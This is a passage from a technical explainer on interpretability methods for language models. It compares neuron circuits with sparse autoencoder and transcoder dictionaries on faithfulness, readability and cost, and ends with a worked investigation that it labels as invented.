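| How does an MLP block compute its output? | No | Partly: the units are exact, but there are many | In outline, through an approximate copy |
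| What distinguishes two tasks? | Rarely, because the circuits overlap | Often | Unclear, though autoencoder features did about as well as neurons |

Explaining where a head attends in terms of features requires extra dictionaries. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaces every attention layer and MLP block of GPT-2 with transcoders. At each layer, one design reproduces the queries and keys, another the values, and a third the MLP output. Only about 10 to 20 query or key features are active on a token, so a researcher can list the query-key feature pairs that raise a head's attention score.

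### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues make the most direct case for neurons, using subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts come in pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", and the metric is the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. They scored nodes on 300 pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones, and set the rest to their average values. They then measured how much of the behaviour remained on 40 new pairs.

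About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control its choice of verb. This result depends on what counts as a neuron. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of an MLP block's output vector. Arora and colleagues instead used the block's middle layer, where the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, and found circuits about 100 times smaller. The output vector has no preferred axes, but the researchers suggest that the nonlinear function encourages a model to align its computations with single neurons in the middle layer.

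With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than equally faithful circuits of autoencoder features. RelP eliminated this difference and needed one backward pass instead of ten. The test also favored the autoencoders, because their reconstruction error could be included in the circuit as a node if it scored highly enough. But the test used short, templated sentences and no transcoders, so it doesn't show that neurons match transcoders on harder tasks.

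The neurons also did well when the search had no counterfactual prompts. The score then treats the counterfactual activation as zero, so it uses the activation itself instead of a difference. This is useful for prompts taken from real use, which rarely have a matched counterfactual.

For a harder case, Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and gave them to the instruction-tuned version of the model. On the Dallas question, an automatic search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

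| Group | Neurons | Example from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | The word "is" when the text concerns state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top prediction for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of the 50 questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

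These six groups match the steps that Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoders in another model. But Arora and colleagues knew those steps when they chose the 23 neurons, and they picked a separate multiplier for each group. The experiment therefore shows that some neurons can play these roles, but it gives little evidence about the other 234.

Like transcoder graphs, neuron circuits found with RelP leave out changes in where later heads attend. Li and Subramani found that the neuron circuits also have little in common from one example to the next.

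### How readable a single neuron is

A small circuit helps only if someone can tell what its neurons do. Researchers turned to dictionaries largely because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that these researchers misread the evidence. Cammarata helped to publish some of that evidence.

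In a well-known example from an image model, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. The original interpretation was that the network had stored the car there for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. His essay proposes instead that a neuron grows from one concept into neighbouring ones, a process he calls recursive generalisation. For instance, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

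In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. Roughly another 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that these percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

The essay contrasts the audit with Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI, which could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in a survey of the reactions that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. The Hindustan Times gives a closer one using GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Better tools must explain some of the rise, but having one main meaning may also be an easier standard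 than the one used in 2023.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to the Hindustan Times, he also worries that it will be hard to guarantee that an account of any neuron is complete. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could have a quite different role when it fires together with another unit.

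Nanda's second objection matters more for some uses than for others. Explaining why a model wrote "Austin" requires knowing what a neuron does on that prompt, but ruling out that the same neuron takes part in something harmful would require knowing what it does on every prompt.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than the rest, although the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

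They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A judge model using the description could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a description as broad as "places in America" would separate most texts about Colorado from random ones. In a harder test, a model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

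A small share of a model's neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The study also found that much of the apparent tidiness in two mixture-of-experts models came from how the router sorts tokens.

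The figure of 286,000 neurons is compatible with a 100-neuron circuit for verb agreement because the circuit only has to preserve one grammatical contrast, with every other neuron held at its average. The 286,000 neurons preserve all of a model's predictions on ordinary text, with every other neuron set to zero. Small neuron circuits are therefore plausible for narrow questions, but they don't imply that anyone could interpret everything a model does on one token.

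Neurons may also be easier to interpret by what they write than by what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied each neuron's contribution to the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron adds "John" when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates that neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron makes the same contribution each time, but someone who saw only the activating texts might call it polysemantic.

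Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to that fact. Low scores for individual neurons are therefore weak evidence that an MLP block doesn't recall the fact, and patching the neurons as a group is a better test.

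### Testing for a named variable

The second track of the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues covers cases where the researcher already knows which concept to look for. The researcher writes a simple causal model of the task, with a variable such as "the letter of the right option", and a method must find the part of a hidden vector that carries this variable. If it succeeds, replacing that part with its value from another prompt changes the language model's answer in the same way that changing the variable changes the causal model's answer.

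Distributed alignment search, which learns from examples of this replacement, did best. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the individual entries of the hidden vector. Mueller and colleagues call those entries neurons, but they are not the units in the MLP's middle layer that Arora and colleagues scored. This result is a reason not to expect a general-purpose dictionary to contain the variable a researcher is looking for, but it doesn't show that MLP neurons would do better.

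Labelled examples seem to help in practical uses too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without any training and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

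A learned direction can work by redirecting attention, as in Tanyel and Ayvaz's film-review experiment, so a researcher who uses one should repeat the patch with attention frozen.

### Costs

Scoring a model's own parts takes compute for every prompt, whereas most of the compute for a dictionary goes into training it before the first prompt. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, with 2 million features and a billion tokens, takes 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. They estimate 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens. At an assumed $2 an hour, the transcoders would cost about $420 and $7,700 to train.

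Exact patching of all 234 components of Gemma 2 2B on 1,000 pairs of 15-token prompts requires running the model on about 3.5 million tokens. Training the dictionary takes nearly 300 times as much text, and each token also updates a dictionary much larger than the model.

That dictionary is large because each feature has one encoder vector, plus one decoder vector for each layer it writes to. If the features are spread evenly over 26 layers, the average feature writes to 13.5 of them, so it has 14.5 vectors of 2,304 numbers. At two bytes per number, 2 million features take up about 134 GB, compared with about 5 GB for the model. Features in ordinary transcoders have only two vectors each, so the same number would take up about 18 GB.

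| For Gemma 2 2B | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons | Cross-layer transcoder, 2 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | None | None | About 210 H100 hours |
| Extra storage | None | None | About 134 GB |
| Estimating the scores for one prompt pair | 3 passes | 3 passes | A backward pass for each feature whose inputs one traces |
| Patching every node exactly, without positions | 234 runs | 239,616 runs | One run for each active feature |

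Reading the results also takes time. The default graph for the acronym "IASG" has 55 nodes, and the neuron circuit for the Dallas question has 257, although the two come from different models and tasks. There are far more connections to read than nodes. Arora and colleagues started with 1,000 neurons, which gave up to 500,000 possible connections per example, and needed about 100,000 of them to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too large for people to interpret easily without better ways of grouping and describing neurons.

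A researcher can study a new model's heads, MLP blocks and neurons as soon as they have its weights. A dictionary may take longer to become available, although volunteers and companies now publish many. Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability tools and data, lists autoencoders for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, among others, and a collection of transcoders for circuit tracing. Before relying on a published dictionary, a researcher should check that it was trained on the same version of the model and, if the question is how an MLP block computes, that it is a transcoder.

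A dictionary can still save compute in the long run because, once trained, it can be reused in every later study of the model. Training one is hardest to justify for a single question about one behaviour.

### Which errors one can check

A wrong gradient estimate is easy to correct, because one patched run measures the true effect of a head or a neuron.

Checking a dictionary is harder. Removing its reconstruction error requires training a better dictionary, and even one with a small error may work differently from the model.

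Subtracting a transcoder feature's decoder vector from the real model's residual stream shows how that direction affects the later layers. It doesn't show whether the MLP block produces the direction in response to the inputs that activate the feature. To test that, a researcher has to change the block's input and compare the change in its real output with the change in the transcoder's output.

A pair of prompts provides one such change. Writing Δ for the counterfactual value minus the clean one, the change in an MLP block's output splits exactly into a part from the features and a part from the error node. Multiplying both by *g*, the gradient of the metric at the block's output, gives

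$$g \cdot \Delta \text{MLP} = \sum_f \Delta z_f\,(g \cdot d_f) + g \cdot \Delta\varepsilon$$

where *z<sub>f</sub>* is a feature's activation, *d<sub>f</sub>* its decoder vector and *ε* the error node. The left side is the block's attribution patching score. The equation therefore shows how much of that score the features account for on the question at hand, which a general measure of reconstruction can't do. It takes only the usual three passes through the model, plus running the transcoder on each prompt.

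### Finding the heads behind a feature or neuron

Component scores and features also work well together. Instead of a logit difference, a researcher can use the activation of one feature as the metric and score the heads that drive it:

$$I_f(n) = z_f\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{cf}})\big) - z_f(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Suppose a feature's activation is 5.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the counterfactual one, and patching one earlier head lowers it to 2.0. That head accounts for 3.0 of the 4.5 difference, or 67%. Attention weights can change freely in this experiment, so it also finds heads that affect the feature by changing where other heads attend. An ordinary transcoder graph would miss these effects.

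The dictionary's reconstruction error matters less here, because we use the feature only to measure the residual stream and the real model does all the computing. The feature's label still has to be right. When the feature is inactive, its activation and gradient are both zero. Using the value before the activation function avoids this.

The same approach works with a neuron as the target. Arora and colleagues score the connection from neuron *s* to neuron *t* by how much *s* contributes to the activation of *t*, then scale this by how much *t* contributes to the output:

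$$\text{Flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{\text{contribution of } s \text{ to } t}{\text{activation of } t} \times \text{score of } t$$

If *s* supplies 1.5 of *t*'s activation of 6.0, and *t* adds 0.8 to the answer's logit, the flow is 0.2. The researchers got the most faithful circuits when they stopped the gradient from passing through the MLP blocks in between, so that each connection counted only the direct effect.

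### One investigation from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know how Gemma 2 2B chooses "have" over "has" after the clean prompt "The secretaries near the cars". The counterfactual prompt is "The secretary near the cars", and the metric is the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has". The results below are invented. Over 100 prompt pairs, the metric averages 2.4 on the clean prompts and −2.0 on the counterfactual ones, a gap of 4.4.

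1. **Compare attention with MLP blocks.** The researcher patches each of the 26 attention sublayers and 26 MLP blocks, which takes 5,200 runs. Attention in layer 13 lowers the metric by 1.8, or 41% of the gap, and the MLP block in layer 17 lowers it by 1.5, or 34%. The other effects are small.
2. **Find the head and the positions.** Patching the eight heads of layer 13 separately takes 800 runs and shows that one of them has nearly the whole effect. Both this head and the MLP block matter only at "cars", the last token.
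3. **Separate the pattern from the values.** Replacing only the head's values has nearly the same effect as replacing its whole output. So the head brings the number of the subject to the last token.

An investigation into where this information travels can stop here. Explaining why the head attends to "secretaries" rather than "cars" requires a different counterfactual prompt and path patching.

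The researcher still has to find out what the MLP block in layer 17 does with the information. Scoring all 9,216 of its neurons takes 300 passes, and patching the top 50 exactly takes another 5,000 runs. Suppose patching the best 12 together lowers the metric by 1.3, compared with 1.5 for patching the whole block. The researcher then doesn't need a dictionary, and can read the texts that activate these 12 neurons, look at which tokens each one promotes, and test the resulting explanation on sentences with a different structure.

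In a less fortunate case, it takes 600 neurons to reach 1.3, and their activating texts have no obvious theme. Now a dictionary might help. If someone has already published a transcoder for this layer, the researcher can use the split between features and error node to find out whether it covers the relevant work:

| | Block's estimated effect | Part from features | Part from the error node | Share from features |
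|---|---|---|---|---|
| First transcoder | −1.4 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 36% |
| Second transcoder | −1.4 | −1.1 | −0.3 | 79% |

The first transcoder leaves most of the effect unexplained, even if its average reconstruction is good. The second is worth reading, and it is also worth checking whether its important features are just copies of neurons the researcher has already scored.

If no suitable transcoder exists, the researcher can train one for layer 17 alone. With 16,384 features, it would have about 75 million parameters and take up 151 MB, so it would need far less compute and storage than a dictionary for the whole model. General interpretability scores often can't show whether a dictionary has captured anything the model learned, so a second dictionary trained on a copy of the model with random weights is a useful control.

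Training dictionaries for all 26 layers makes sense only if the researcher expects to ask many questions about how this model computes, rather than where the computation happens. Even then, the researcher can use the head in layer 13 to check the result. If a feature in layer 17 represents a plural subject, patching that head should lower the feature's activation, but changing "cars" to "car" should not.
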